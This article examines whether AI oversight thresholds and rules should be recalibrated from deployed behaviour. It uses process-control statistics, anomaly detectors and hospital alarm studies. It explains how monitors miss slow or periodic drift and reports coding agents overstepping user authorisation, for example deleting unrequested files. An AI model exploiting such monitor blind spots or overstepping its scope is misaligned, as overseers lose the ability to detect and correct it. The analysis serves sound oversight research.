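# Should oversight criteria be recalibrated to match how deployed AI models behave?

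## What oversight criteria are and why they get changed

An oversight criterion is any standard people use to judge how an AI model behaves, such as a threshold that triggers an alarm, a written rule, or a condition for release. The companies that build large AI models apply these criteria to deployed models and revise them often, partly because use reveals things that pre-release tests missed. A revision can fix a flawed criterion, but it can also redefine good behaviour as whatever the model already does. Outsiders may find it hard to tell the two apart.

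*Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) uses "oversight" more narrowly, only for governance and review after the fact, and uses "control" for whatever prevents a failure before or while it happens. In one example that combines the two, an anomaly detector runs unattended and alerts a person when something looks odd, and the person then steps in. Oversight and control both need a criterion, which is somebody's decision about what counts as odd or forbidden.

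### Alarm thresholds, written rules and release thresholds

A monitor is a program or person that scores a model's activity and raises an alarm when the score crosses a threshold. Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, uses a language model to edit files and run commands to finish a programming task. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a mode in which a second model checks the agent's riskier actions before they run and blocks those that look dangerous or that the user never authorised. The agent may then try another way. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the software stops the agent and asks the user how to proceed. The count of blocks is the score, and three and twenty are the thresholds. Anthropic chose these thresholds and wrote the twenty-odd default rules on what to block, which users can edit. Auto mode has been the default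 on several of the company's plans since August 2026, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

Monitors make two kinds of error. A false alarm is a flag on acceptable activity, and the false alarm rate is the share of acceptable activity that the monitor flags. A missed case is unacceptable activity that gets through. Anthropic tested its monitor on 10,000 real actions from its own employees' sessions, and it blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. On 52 real cases of an agent overstepping, it let 17% through. The monitor works in two stages. The quick first stage, which is instructed to err on the side of blocking, missed only 6.6% of the bad actions but flagged 8.5% of the harmless ones. Making a monitor more or less cautious reduces one kind of error and increases the other.

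The miss rate is uncertain because it comes from only 52 cases. The true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%, and it may not apply to other cases. In a later study, Anthropic showed one clearly dangerous command to each of 1,053 paid testers. The testers caught 13.6% of these commands, which were different from the earlier cases. Auto mode caught 89%, so it missed 11%.

Written rules cover some of the same conduct. A specification is a developer's written account of how its models are meant to behave, and the best-known examples are OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) and Anthropic's constitution for Claude. One rule in the *Model Spec* covers models that act on a person's behalf. The model and the user must share an understanding of which sub-goals the model may pursue, which side effects are acceptable and when the model must stop and ask. The model must always ask before taking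 an out-of-scope action, even one that seems to be in the user's interest. The user or the product's design sets the scope in each case, but OpenAI sets the rule itself, and users cannot override it. Any OpenAI employee may propose a change to the text, and a broad group from across the company approves the final version, according to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026).

A release threshold is a level of capability or risk at which a developer says it needs stronger safeguards or must halt. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches "High" capability until the company has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. At "Critical" capability, it also requires safeguards during development. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends which safeguards to require, OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a board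 committee oversees the decision. What counts as "sufficiently" minimized is a matter of judgement, so the criterion can loosen even if its wording stays the same.

OpenAI confirmed in its *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) that the older framework remains its foundation for managing the most serious risks. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, lists twelve developers that have published similar documents. Other developers also revise their policies. For example, version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect less than three years after version 1.0.

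### What is usual and what is acceptable

A baseline describes how a model usually behaves and is computed from its own activity. A standard states how the model ought to behave, and is justified by something other than the model's actual behavior. An alarm triggered by activity above "three times last month's average" uses a baseline, while one triggered by "any deletion of a file the user did not mention" uses a standard. Most of the argument over recalibration depends on whether people keep the two separate.

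Manufacturers have for decades had to distinguish what a process produces from what the customer requires. In *Process Capability Analysis*, a guide for the wood industry, Leavengood and Reeb (2015) give the example of a customer who wants wood with a moisture content of 6%, give or take 1 point. The producer's process is stable at 10%, give or take 5 points, so its charts show a process under control even though most of the wood is unusable. They call the actual range the "voice of the process" and the required range the "voice of the customer", and remark that the two are generally unrelated.

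Their less extreme example comes with arithmetic. An invented firm makes wooden handles and needs moisture between 4% and 8%. Its process holds steady at an average of 6.5%, with a standard deviation (the typical distance of a reading from the average) of 1.12 points. The usual measure of whether such a process is good enough, which NIST's *What is Process Capability?* sets out in general form, is

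Cpk = the smaller of (upper limit − average) / 3sd and (average − lower limit) / 3sd.

For the handles, the smaller value is (8 − 6.5) / (3 × 1.12), or about 0.45. Anything below 1 is poor. Leavengood and Reeb estimate that about 10% of the handles fall outside the limits, even though the process is stable.

The average and standard deviation in that formula are baseline because they come from the process, while the limits come from the customer. It is routine for a firm to recompute its average every month. But if it also moved the limits to three standard deviations either side of that average, Cpk would rise to exactly 1 even though the handles were as damp as before.

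Quality engineers have separate names for the two activities. Prins, in *NIST/SEMATECH Engineering Statistics Handbook Chapter 6*, describes statistical process control as comparing what is happening today with what happened previously, and statistical quality control as inspecting enough product to ensure a specified level of quality. Guidance for AI systems also touches on this distinction. *RAIMON01-BP02 Set operational performance baselines and apply methods for drift detection*, a guideline from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, advises customers to compute baselines from early production data and notes that actual performance "may vary from your release criteria thresholds". This is sensible advice for noticing change, but if the model performed poorly from the start, the baseline will reflect poor performance, and a baseline that moves along with the model can miss a slow decline.

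### Why alarms can double

Suppose a monitor with Anthropic's error rates, 0.4% false alarms and 17% missed cases, watches 10,000 actions a month by a coding agent. In an ordinary month, 20 of those actions are out of bounds. The monitor catches about 17 of them and raises about 40 false alarms, for a total of 57 alarms. The next month it raises 113. The increase could have four quite different causes.

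The measurement may be off. A software update that raises the false alarm rate from 0.4% to just under 1% would produce the extra alarms by itself, with no change in the agent's behaviour. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a fault of this type. The researchers built 500 harmless tasks with a trap in each, such as a request to tidy a folder that also holds the only copy of a set of production credentials, and wrote automatic checks to detect when an agent went beyond what the user had authorised. A human then re-judged a sample of 50 runs. The checks had caught every real violation, but about a quarter of the runs they flagged contained no violation, and all of those errors came from one faulty check. The paper also notes that a monitor which sees only the agent's shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) misses reads and edits that the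 agent makes through its built-in tools. If a company closed this gap, its count would jump because the monitor had improved.

The users or their tasks may have changed. An agent might overstep in 0.1% of its actions when a request spells out the limits and in 1.1% when it does not. If a tenth of requests are vague, the agent commits 20 violations in 10,000 actions. If nearly four fifths are vague, it commits 88, and the same monitor raises 113 alarms, even though the model has not changed. Qu and colleagues tested a similar effect on 76 selected scenarios. When they removed the paragraph that stated what the user had authorised, Claude Code running Claude Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 15.8% of runs, up from 3.9%. The effect is probably much smaller in general. With another model, GLM-4.6, the gap shrank from 17.1 percentage points to 2.6 when they also varied the tasks in other ways.

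The choice of product mattered more. Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 1.1% of runs inside OpenHands, an open-source agent that stops to ask, and in 27.7% inside Claude Code with its permission checks off. If customers move to a product in which the model oversteps more often, a developer who looks only at the total could easily conclude that the model had got worse. The developer should correct the number of alarms it expects that month but keep the rule against overstepping, even when requests are vague.

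The rule may also have been wrong. All 56 extra alarms might come from agents installing software packages, under a rule that forbids any change to the user's system. Anthropic's defaults exempt packages that the project already lists as requirements. Other rules are more debatable. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of about 7,400 coding tasks, counts an agent at fault if it fails to read a required file or reads other files without need. Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.5, broke this combined rule in 23% of code-writing tasks, but altered documentation it should have left alone in only about 2%. Careful programmers often read one more file before editing a program, so a developer who adopted the rule might reasonably drop the part about extra reading after a few months. But blaming the rule is also the most convenient explanation, because a long list of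 violations can come from either a bad rule or a model that keeps breaking a good one.

The remaining possibility is that the model falls short. The monitor works, the tasks are the same and the rule is sound, but violations have risen from 20 to 88. Alarms understate the increase. They have only doubled, while violations have more than quadrupled, because the alarm count included 40 false alarms from the start. Do and colleagues report behaviour that is hard to explain any other way. The open-source agent smolagents, running GPT-5, deleted files that nobody had asked it to delete in 24% of file-management tasks. GPT-5 is no longer a current model, so the figure is a better guide to the kind of failure than to how common it is now. When the model is the cause, the criterion doesn't need correcting. The developer can retrain, restrict or withdraw the model, whereas raising the threshold would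 bring alarms back down to 57 without reducing violations.

The total is 113 in all four cases, so to tell which one occurred, somebody has to read a sample of the actions, including some the monitor did not flag, and compare similar tasks across the two months. In practice, several causes are also likely to occur together. A new product can bring vaguer requests and a less careful agent in the same week, and a developer who notices the first change may stop looking before finding the second.

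### A coding agent that changes slowly

An invented case makes the problem easier to follow over time. A developer deploys a coding agent and records, each day, the share of its actions that fall outside the task the user assigned. At the end of the first month the developer computes the average of the daily figures and their standard deviation (sd). From then on it expresses each day's rate as a distance from that first month:

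score = (today's rate − first-month average) / first-month sd.

If the average was 2.0% and the standard deviation (sd) was 0.2 percentage points, a day at 2.2% scores 1. After the first month, the underlying rate starts to rise by 0.1 sd (0.02 percentage points) a day. Ordinary variation between days is about ten times as large, so comparing one day with the next won't reveal the rise. After 30 days of this increase, the rate is 2.6%, which is 3 sd above the original. After 100 days, it is 4.0%, which is 10 sd above the original and double it.

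The first month's rate of 2.0% gives the developer a baseline, but nobody has shown that it was acceptable. The developer also can't tell from the rise alone what caused it. The developer may have improved the monitor in small steps, users may be giving the agent larger and vaguer jobs as they come to trust it, the definition of the task may be too narrow for how people now work, or the agent may be getting worse at staying within bounds.

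Whether the developer should recalibrate depends on which of two questions it is asking. The first is whether it may use deployment data on what the agent did, for whom and with what results to conclude that a threshold or rule needs changing. The second is whether the model's behaviour may by itself justify a criterion, so that 4.0% becomes acceptable because that is the agent's current rate.

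## Alarm thresholds computed from the model's own behaviour

Many monitoring tools set their own alarm thresholds. They record how a system has behaved lately, treat that as normal, and raise an alarm when new activity differs from it by too much. As the system changes, the software recalibrates the threshold every few days or weeks, and nobody has to decide whether it should. These tools are good at catching sudden changes, but they can miss a slow enough change, however large it eventually becomes.

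### How a detector computes what is normal

CloudWatch, AWS's monitoring service, includes a typical anomaly detector. The customer picks a number to track, such as the share of tasks that an AI agent hands over to a person. According to AWS's *Using CloudWatch anomaly detection*, the software fits a statistical model to up to two weeks of past values, accounting for any trend and any hourly, daily or weekly cycle. The model produces a band of expected values, and the customer chooses its width and whether to raise an alarm above it, below it or both. If Monday mornings are always busy, the band allows for that, whereas a single fixed limit doesn't change with the time of week.

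The software then keeps retraining the model as the values change. Customers sometimes find that a band has moved although they never touched it, and an AWS support page explains that the software continually re-evaluates the model against recent data. Customers can still exclude an unusual period, such as the day of a software release, from the training data and choose how fast the band adapts. AWS's *AnomalyDetectorConfiguration* warns that faster adaptation "increases the chance that the model treats a real, lasting change as normal".

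For AI agents, AWS's *AGENTOPS05-BP02 Monitor agent behavior patterns and detect anomalies* recommends setting baselines from two to four weeks of data on measures such as how often the agent uses each tool, how many reasoning steps it takes and how often it asks a person to step in. AWS advises customers to keep these baselines "updated continually as normal behavior evolves". It suggests a rolling window that covers the most recent week of data for agents that developers are still changing, and the most recent month or longer for stable ones.

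Its main reason is that normal behaviour shifts as people use an agent more, so "a baseline frozen at deployment will eventually flag every day as anomalous". Staff who receive many false alarms start to ignore the real ones. AWS also expects moving baselines to reveal gradual changes that never cross a fixed limit, such as a slowly rising rate of handovers. They do so only if the change is fast compared with how quickly the baseline moves, as the arithmetic below shows.

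The guidance combines baselines with human review of unusual behaviour and direct escalation of anything relevant to security. In companion advice on security, AWS recommends separate alarms on the scores that automatic evaluators give an agent's work. These evaluators can apply a standard that doesn't depend on the agent's past average.

### Thresholds that hold the number of alarms steady

Suppose a monitor gives every action by a coding agent a risk score and raises an alarm on any score higher than 99% of the scores from the last 30 days. If today's actions resemble last month's, about 1% of them will set off an alarm, whether the agent does nothing worse than open an unnecessary file or deletes customers' data every hour. That 1% follows from how the threshold is defined, so it isn't evidence of how risky the agent's behaviour is.

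If the agent gets worse, a rolling threshold produces extra alarms only while the agent is changing. If the scores follow a bell curve and their average rises by a hundredth of a standard deviation a day, the threshold rises after a lag, and the monitor flags about 1.5% of actions while the rise continues. The original threshold would have flagged about 9% of actions after 100 days and 37% after 200. When the average stops rising, the rolling threshold catches up within 30 days and the monitor goes back to flagging 1%.

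A percentile is still a sensible way to choose which actions people should review. Reviewers get the riskiest 1% of actions each day, so their workload stays predictable. But the developer can't cite the steady number of alarms as evidence that the agent is behaving consistently, because the number would be much the same even if its behaviour had changed.

Statisticians have a more refined way to hold an error rate constant. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, start from forecasts that give a range instead of a single figure, with the aim that the true value should fall inside the range, say, 90% of the time. The usual method (conformal inference) sets the width of the range from the errors of past forecasts. Its guarantee requires past and future data to be interchangeable, and that fails when conditions change. Gibbs and Candès therefore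 adjust the range after every forecast:

α(t+1) = α(t) + γ × (α − err(t)).

Here α is the target miss rate, for example 0.1. The working rate α(t) sets the next range, and a lower α(t) makes the range wider. err(t) is 1 if the true value fell outside the range at step t and 0 if it fell inside. A larger step size γ makes the method adapt faster but also makes the ranges fluctuate more.

The experiments used a γ of 0.005. With a 10% target, each miss lowers the working rate by 0.0045 and each hit raises it by 0.0005. Nine hits cancel one miss, so the working rate holds steady only when one forecast in ten misses. If misses are more common than that, the ranges keep widening until the miss rate falls to 10%.

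The guarantee holds for any sequence of data at all. Over T forecasts, the average miss rate differs from the target by at most

(the larger of α(1) and 1 − α(1), plus γ) / (T × γ).

The proof first bounds the working rate. If the rate falls below zero, the range covers every possible value, so no forecast can miss and the rate must rise again. A similar argument stops it from rising far above 1. Because the working rate is bounded, the miss rate can't stay above its target for long. With a 10% target, a starting rate of 0.1 and γ at 0.005, the miss rate after T forecasts can differ from the target by at most 181/T, so after 10,000 forecasts it must lie between about 8.2% and 11.8%.

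Gibbs and Candès tested the method on forecasts of stock price volatility. During the 2008 financial crisis, forecasts for the mortgage company Fannie Mae fell well short of 90% coverage when the working rate stayed fixed, while the adaptive version stayed close to 90%. They had picked Fannie Mae and three other stocks from a set of 12 because the fixed version clearly failed on them, but the adaptive version did well on all 12.

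*Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) points out that this guarantee is weaker than the usual one because coverage holds only on average over the whole stream of data. Misses can cluster in one week if later forecasts make up for them. The guarantee also doesn't limit the width of the ranges, so in a crisis the method may reach 90% coverage with ranges too wide to be useful.

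A developer could use the method to forecast a coding agent's daily rate of out-of-scope actions and raise an alarm whenever the actual rate fell outside the forecast range. Over the long run, the alarm would go off about one day in ten, whether the agent overstepped in 2% of its actions or in 40%. The developer couldn't use this alarm rate to judge whether the agent's behaviour was acceptable, because it only reflects how often the forecasts miss.

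The developer might instead adapt the threshold so that the monitor flags 1% of acceptable actions. That would control the false alarm rate, but not how many bad actions get through. It would also take a lot of human work, because a person has to judge whether an agent's action was acceptable. Gibbs and Candès designed their method for cases where the true value becomes known after every forecast, as a share price does each day.

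### Why a moving average misses a slow rise

In the running example, the coding agent's out-of-scope rate rises from 2.0% by 0.1 sd a day. Suppose the developer stops comparing each day with the first month and uses a moving average:

new baseline = (1 − w) × old baseline + w × today's rate.

The weight w sets how much each new day counts. At w = 0.05, a new day makes up 5% of the baseline, and its influence halves in about two weeks.

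Let the gap be the difference between today's rate and the baseline as it stood yesterday. Overnight, the baseline moves up by w times the gap, which closes part of it, while the agent's rate rises by a further amount d. So

tomorrow's gap = (1 − w) × today's gap + d.

The gap stops growing once the baseline gains as much each day as the agent does. That happens when w × gap = d, or

gap = d / w.

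With d at 0.1 sd and w at 0.05, the gap settles at 2 sd. The developer has set the alarm at 3 sd, so, ignoring random variation, it never goes off.

| Days since the rise began | Out-of-scope rate | Moving baseline | Gap from moving baseline | Gap from first month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2% | 2.04% | 0.8 sd | 1 sd |
| 30 | 2.6% | 2.29% | 1.6 sd | 3 sd |
| 60 | 3.2% | 2.82% | 1.9 sd | 6 sd |
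| 100 | 4.0% | 3.60% | 2.0 sd | 10 sd |

After a year the rate would be 9.3%, and the gap would still be 2 standard deviations. An alarm set at 3 standard deviations misses any steady rise slower than 3 × w standard deviations a day, which is 0.15 here.

A slower baseline works better. At w = 0.01, the gap would eventually reach 10 sd and would cross the alarm level on day 36, only six days later than with the first month as a fixed baseline. But legitimate changes would also set off alarms for longer. With a plain average of the previous n days, the gap settles at d × (n + 1) / 2, which is 0.4 sd for a one-week window and 1.55 sd for a 30-day one. Neither the weekly nor the monthly window that AWS suggests would therefore catch this rise. The window would have to be about two months long.

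Random variation helps the developer somewhat. With the gap at 2 sd, a day has to be only 1 sd worse than the trend to cross the alarm level, which happens on about one day in six. If nothing had changed, chance alone would push about one day in 740 over the upper limit (a probability of 0.00135, according to NIST's *What are Control Charts?*). A developer who counted the alarms would notice the difference.

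But a detector that recomputes the standard deviation along with the average loses most of this help. The rise spreads out the recent figures, so the detector treats it as ordinary variation. With the same weights as before, the standard deviation grows to about 2.2 times its original size, which raises the alarm level from 3 to about 6.6 original standard deviations, and alarms practically stop. A detector that also models trends, as CloudWatch's does, may produce even fewer alarms, because a forecast that extends the trend already includes tomorrow's rise.

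The same NIST page offers a simple partial remedy, which is to check which side of the centre line the points fall on. Even when every point lies inside the limits, the pattern can show that something is wrong, for instance if the first 25 of 30 points fall above the line and the last 5 below it. In the example, a gap of 2 standard deviations puts nearly 98% of days above the moving average, when about half should be, so this check would reveal the rise within a few weeks. Cumulative-sum tests, which add up small departures from a fixed target, build on a similar idea.

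### Control limits and specification limits

Manufacturers have computed limits from a process's own behaviour since the 1920s. Walter Shewhart of Bell Telephone Laboratories sketched a modern control chart in a May 1924 memorandum. The chart has a centre line at the process average and a control limit on either side, usually three standard deviations away.

NIST's *Process or Product Monitoring and Control* divides the work into two phases. In Phase I, engineers compute limits from past data and investigate any points that fall outside them. They may discard some of those points and recompute the limits. In Phase II, they use the final limits to monitor the process. CloudWatch also computes its band from past data, but it can retrain without anyone investigating what changed.

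Even carefully made control limits show only whether a process is predictable. If a process is stable but its output is unacceptable, NIST's *What to do if "In Control" but Unacceptable?* recommends improving the process. Whether output is acceptable depends on the specification limits, which the textbook chapter *Process capability* describes as tolerances that customers may require.

For the wooden handles, the upper control limit would be about 9.9% moisture, above the customer's limit of 8%. A control chart for individual handles could therefore fail to flag a handle with 9% moisture.

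The coding agent ends up in the same position. On day 100 its moving baseline is 3.60%, so with the original standard deviation the upper control limit is 4.20% and a rate of 4.0% raises no alarm. Suppose the developer had also decided, based on the cost of undoing unwanted changes, that customers could tolerate at most 3.0%. The underlying rate would have crossed that limit on day 50, regardless of the baseline. Choosing such a limit is hard because the developer of a general-purpose agent may have thousands of customers with different tolerances, whereas a buyer of wooden handles knows how dry the wood has to be. But that difficulty is a poor reason to base the limit on the agent's current rate.

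Manufacturers can also combine the two kinds of limit. ISO 7870-3 (2020) describes an acceptance control chart, which allows a process's average to vary within a set zone and can show whether it has shifted beyond that zone.

A small computer security test helps show whether unusual behaviour is a good indicator of harm. In *From Noise to Signal*, Henshaw and Karmakar (2026) built 75 login scenarios on a test network, some normal and some suspicious. OpenSearch, a tool that looks for departures from earlier behaviour, missed 74.5% of the suspicious ones. An attacker who spreads login attempts over a long period may never depart far enough from earlier behaviour to be detected. Wazuh, which relies on fixed rules, did little better, missing 68.6%. Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model, did best, missing 11.8%, but it had the advantage of being given a description of each scenario and a list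 of behavioural cues to consider. The results suggest that a detector has to consider what the activity means, and that a fixed limit is not enough if it is the wrong limit.

Google Cloud's default detectors for AI agents already look for threats on a published industry list, including tool misuse and privilege abuse, according to its *Agent Anomaly Detection overview*. An agent that misused its tools every day would still match the pattern for tool misuse.

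### What a fixed baseline can miss

The obvious response to the moving-average problem is to use a fixed baseline. *Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) proposes an index that does this for groups of AI agents. It compares an agent's later behaviour with its first 20 interactions on 12 measures, such as choice of tools and length of answers, and signals drift if the score stays below 0.75 for three windows in a row. Small changes would then add up instead of being absorbed into the baseline. However, Rath's results all come from simulation, so they don't show how fast real agents change. The index also mostly measures stability, so an agent that was bad from the start could still score well.

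Hong (2026), in *The Boiling Frog Threshold*, tested fixed baselines on four simulated robots that had learned to move around. For each robot, Hong trained a second neural network to predict the next sensor readings and used the size of its prediction errors as the anomaly score. Each run lasted up to 1,000 steps, and the first 300 were undisturbed and supplied the baseline. Hong then added a growing error to the robot's velocity readings, testing 16 rates of growth, with 80 runs for each combination of settings.

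Three families of detector monitored the prediction errors. One compared a running average of the errors with the baseline, another tracked how much the errors varied, and the third flagged errors above a high percentile of the baseline. In every family, almost no runs raised an alarm below a certain rate of drift, and nearly all did slightly above it. This limit depended on the robot and the detector's settings. For one robot, HalfCheetah, it ranged from about 0.0003 to 0.004 per step within a single family. Giving the prediction network more capacity made its predictions more accurate but did not change the limit.

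These detectors missed slow drift even though Hong had fixed every baseline before the drift began. The reason probably differs from the one in the moving-average example. Hong's runs ended 700 steps after the drift started, and a slower drift might have crossed the threshold in a longer run. With a moving baseline, a longer run would not help.

Hong also tried an error that swung up and down every 100 steps instead of growing. No detector caught it on any robot, at any strength. Hong attributes this to the swings cancelling out and leaving no trace in the prediction errors. The periodic error was also much smaller than the growing one at the same setting, because the growing error increased at every step, but size can't fully explain the result. The strongest periodic error reached 0.5, while the slowest drift that detectors reliably found in HalfCheetah reached only about 0.2 by the end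 of a run.

The result still needs to be replicated. On another robot, Walker2d, detectors raised alarms in 12% to 44% of runs with almost no drift, so some alarms in the periodic runs were probably false too. Commercial detectors can miss a periodic fault for a simpler reason. If an agent oversteps every Friday, a model with a weekly cycle will eventually include the fault in its normal range for Fridays.

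The one-legged robot, Hopper, often fell over before any alarm went off. When the error grew by 0.05 per step, Hopper fell after 25 steps on average, but the detectors needed about 50 steps of data, so none went off. Hopper is an extreme case, since it fell in about half of its runs even with almost no drift. Hong's figures also come from robots with faulty sensors, so they don't apply to language models. But a coding agent can delete a production database with a single command before its daily average changes, and preventing that requires checking the command itself.

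## When deployment data justifies moving a threshold

Developers usually choose a monitor's first threshold before many people have used the model, so they must guess how often the monitor will raise an alarm and how many of the alarms will matter. Records of real use can show that they guessed wrong. The best argument for recalibration is that a badly chosen threshold can produce so many false alarms that reviewers catch less harm than they would with a threshold that looks more lenient.

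### Why most alerts can be false

Suppose 1 session in 10,000 with an AI agent is harmful, and a monitor catches 90% of harmful sessions with a false alarm rate of 1%. In a million sessions, 100 are harmful and the monitor catches 90 of them. It also flags 1% of the 999,900 harmless sessions, which is 9,999. Only 90 of its 10,089 alerts are real, or about 1 in 112. In general,

share of alerts that are real = (h × c) / (h × c + (1 − h) × f),

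where h is the share of sessions that are harmful, c is the share of those that the monitor catches and f is the false alarm rate. A better catch rate barely helps. Even a monitor that caught every harmful session would be right only once in 101 alerts, because harmless sessions are so much more common.

Now suppose that raising the threshold cuts the false alarm rate to 0.1% and the catch rate to 80%. The monitor raises about 1,080 alerts, of which 80 are real. If the developer's staff can review 1,000 alerts and pick them at random, they would find about 74 harmful sessions, compared with about 9 under the old threshold, even though the monitor flags slightly fewer harmful sessions overall. They could also keep the old threshold and read the highest-scoring alerts first, which in practice amounts to raising it.

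The argument is weaker when software acts on an alert without waiting for a person, because every extra missed case is then a real loss. Anthropic accepted such a loss when it added the second stage to its coding monitor. For 10,000 actions that include 20 violations, the second stage prevents about 800 wrongful blocks but lets through about two more violations. Anthropic describes the result as a substantial improvement for users who would otherwise turn the checks off, but arguably a step backwards for those who carefully approve every action themselves.

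It is hard to keep reviewing permission requests carefully. Claude Code users approve 97% of the requests they see, according to Anthropic. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so the figure doesn't prove that people have stopped reading. Better evidence comes from the company's study of paid testers, who blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more other requests. Some users avoid the requests altogether, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks off.

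### What happened when hospitals widened alarm limits

Hospitals have dealt with this problem for much longer. Alarm fatigue is the tendency of staff to ignore alarms, or respond to them more slowly, after hearing too many that don't matter. For *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time* (2015), Bonafide, Lin and colleagues filmed 36 nurses at a children's hospital for 210 hours. They found that 99% of the alarms about patients' vital signs and heart rhythm required no action on the general ward, and 87% required none in intensive care.

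The researchers then measured how long nurses took to respond to potentially critical alarms when nobody was in the room. On the ward, the estimated response time was 7.7 minutes if the patient had set off fewer than 30 needless alarms in the previous two hours, and 15.6 minutes if there had been 80 or more. In intensive care it rose from 2.8 to 8.5 minutes.

These estimates come from a statistical model, and the raw ward figures are less consistent. The median response was slightly faster for the patients with the most needless alarms, at 8.3 minutes, than for those with the fewest, at 9.8. But the slow responses were much slower in the group with the most, where nurses took 58 minutes to answer three quarters of the alarms, compared with 18 minutes in the group with the fewest. Bonafide and colleagues also had too few nurses and patients to adjust for workload or severity of illness, so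 busier nurses may account for some of the delay.

*Reducing Alarm Burden in a Level IV Neonatal Intensive Care Unit* (McCauley, Schroeder and colleagues, 2021) describes an effort to reduce alarms in a Mayo Clinic unit for newborn babies. Staff tried to keep the blood oxygen saturation of babies who needed extra oxygen between 90% and 95%, and an advisory alarm sounded whenever a baby's level was outside that range for more than 10 seconds. The team observed how staff responded to 179 of these alarms. Three of the 131 alarms that stopped by themselves had needed a response, compared with half of the 48 that staff silenced by hand.

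The team therefore set out to reduce the alarms that stopped by themselves. In steps, it widened the alarm limits to 86% and 97%, doubled the delay to 20 seconds and tried a new sensor. These alarms fell from 14 per patient per hour to 5, and later settled at 6 without the new sensor. The babies spent 50% of their time in the target range both before and after the changes.

The hospital moved the threshold but kept its standard, a target range of 90% to 95%, so it could use that standard to check whether the new threshold was doing harm. The check was fairly weak, because the project covered only 40 babies and an average can hide a few long or deep drops in oxygen. Follow-up checks after the project ended counted alarms but did not report time in the target range, so they could have missed a later decline. The benefit to staff was also uncertain. The share who had seen alarm fatigue delay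 an urgent response fell from 37% to 34%, which could easily be chance.

Other hospitals have had mixed results. ECRI's *Getting a Handle on Telemetry Alarms* describes a project on heart monitors that cut audible alarms from nearly 90,000 a week to just under 10,000, with no negative effect on patient safety. Staff slightly widened some limits, adjusted settings to each patient's usual heart rhythm and changed the electrodes every day, which prevents false readings. But six weeks is a short time to notice a rare harm. Sowan, Gomez and colleagues (2016), in *Changes in Default Alarm Settings and Standard In-Service are Insufficient*, found that new default settings and staff training were not enough to reduce alarm fatigue in one intensive care unit.

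### When the same threshold starts to measure something else

A threshold that worked well at launch can also go wrong because people start using the model differently. Suppose a monitor for a coding agent gives higher scores to sessions that change many files. At launch, customers mostly ask for small repairs, and a session that changes 200 files is suspicious. A year later, many customers ask the agent to move a whole program to a new programming language, which means changing every file. The same threshold now mostly picks out large jobs.

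Raising the threshold until the monitor again flags 1% of harmless sessions may be the right correction, but the developer also has to check what share of harmful sessions still score above the new threshold. If that share has fallen from 90% to 60%, no single threshold will restore the monitor's original performance. The developer would need to retrain the monitor or set separate thresholds for small repairs and large jobs.

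The same thing can happen to scores that are meant as probabilities. When a monitor is well calibrated, about 20% of the sessions it gives a 20% chance of being harmful turn out to be harmful. If the mix of sessions changes, the scores can stop matching the actual rates of harm without any visible error. Several methods published in 2026 are designed to detect the change, so that a developer knows when to recalibrate.

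Farran (2026) points out in *When Your Model Stops Working* that a developer who tests a monitor every day, with a 5% chance of a false alarm each time, should expect about 18 false alarms a year even if nothing changes. Farran's detector, PITMonitor, limits the risk of a false alarm over the whole life of the system. For each forecast, it records where the actual outcome fell within the range the model predicted. It then places imaginary bets that these positions will cluster in particular places, and raises an alarm if the winnings reach 20 times the original stake. If the pattern of positions is stable, the bets make no profit on average, and the chance that the winnings ever reach that level is at most 5%.

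Farran tested it on 10,000 simulated streams of data, each with 2,500 cases before a change and 2,500 after. The detector caught the change in 96.2% of streams and raised a false alarm first in the other 3.8%. The average delay was 77 cases for a sudden change and 189 for a gradual one, but 1,919 for a change that started in a small part of the data and spread. An older detector, ADWIN, did better on every measure in this test, with 99.1% detection and delays of 27 to 115 cases, although it has no guarantee over an unlimited period.

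PITMonitor also raises an alarm when calibration improves. A developer whose retrained monitor gives more accurate probabilities may get the same alarm as one whose monitor has deteriorated, and has to inspect the outcomes to tell which happened. PITMonitor raises no alarm for a model that was badly calibrated from the start and stayed that way. An alarm is therefore a reason to investigate, but the developer can't use it alone to decide which way to move a threshold.

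A test can avoid the first problem by detecting only harmful changes. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) describes one that responds only to an excessive decline in performance. To use such a test, the developer needs a standard that defines what level of performance is satisfactory and how much decline is too much.

Detectors can also miss real changes. *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications* (2026) reports a robot experiment with three sizes of drift and 20 runs at each. A betting-style monitor raised an alarm in none of the runs with the smallest drift, 3 with the middle one and 9 with the largest.

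AI safety monitors pose a further difficulty because nobody learns the true answer for most sessions. In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, Leong (2026) tested a detector that uses only the scores from classifiers that label text as safe or unsafe. It compares the most recent 100 or 200 scores with a fixed set from the start. In 86.8% of 800 runs, covering four classifiers and five kinds of change, the detector raised an alarm after the change and stayed quiet on matching unchanged data. But the original text was harmless and most of the new text was harmful, which makes the change unusually easy to detect. Leong notes that the test measures a shift in scores, which doesn't show that the classifier has become less accurate.

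Leong also found that the detector's false alarm rate was 5.4 times as high on a realistic mixture of traffic, unless the detector was first recalibrated on similar traffic. This is good evidence for recalibration, since tests before release are unlikely to contain the full variety of real requests.

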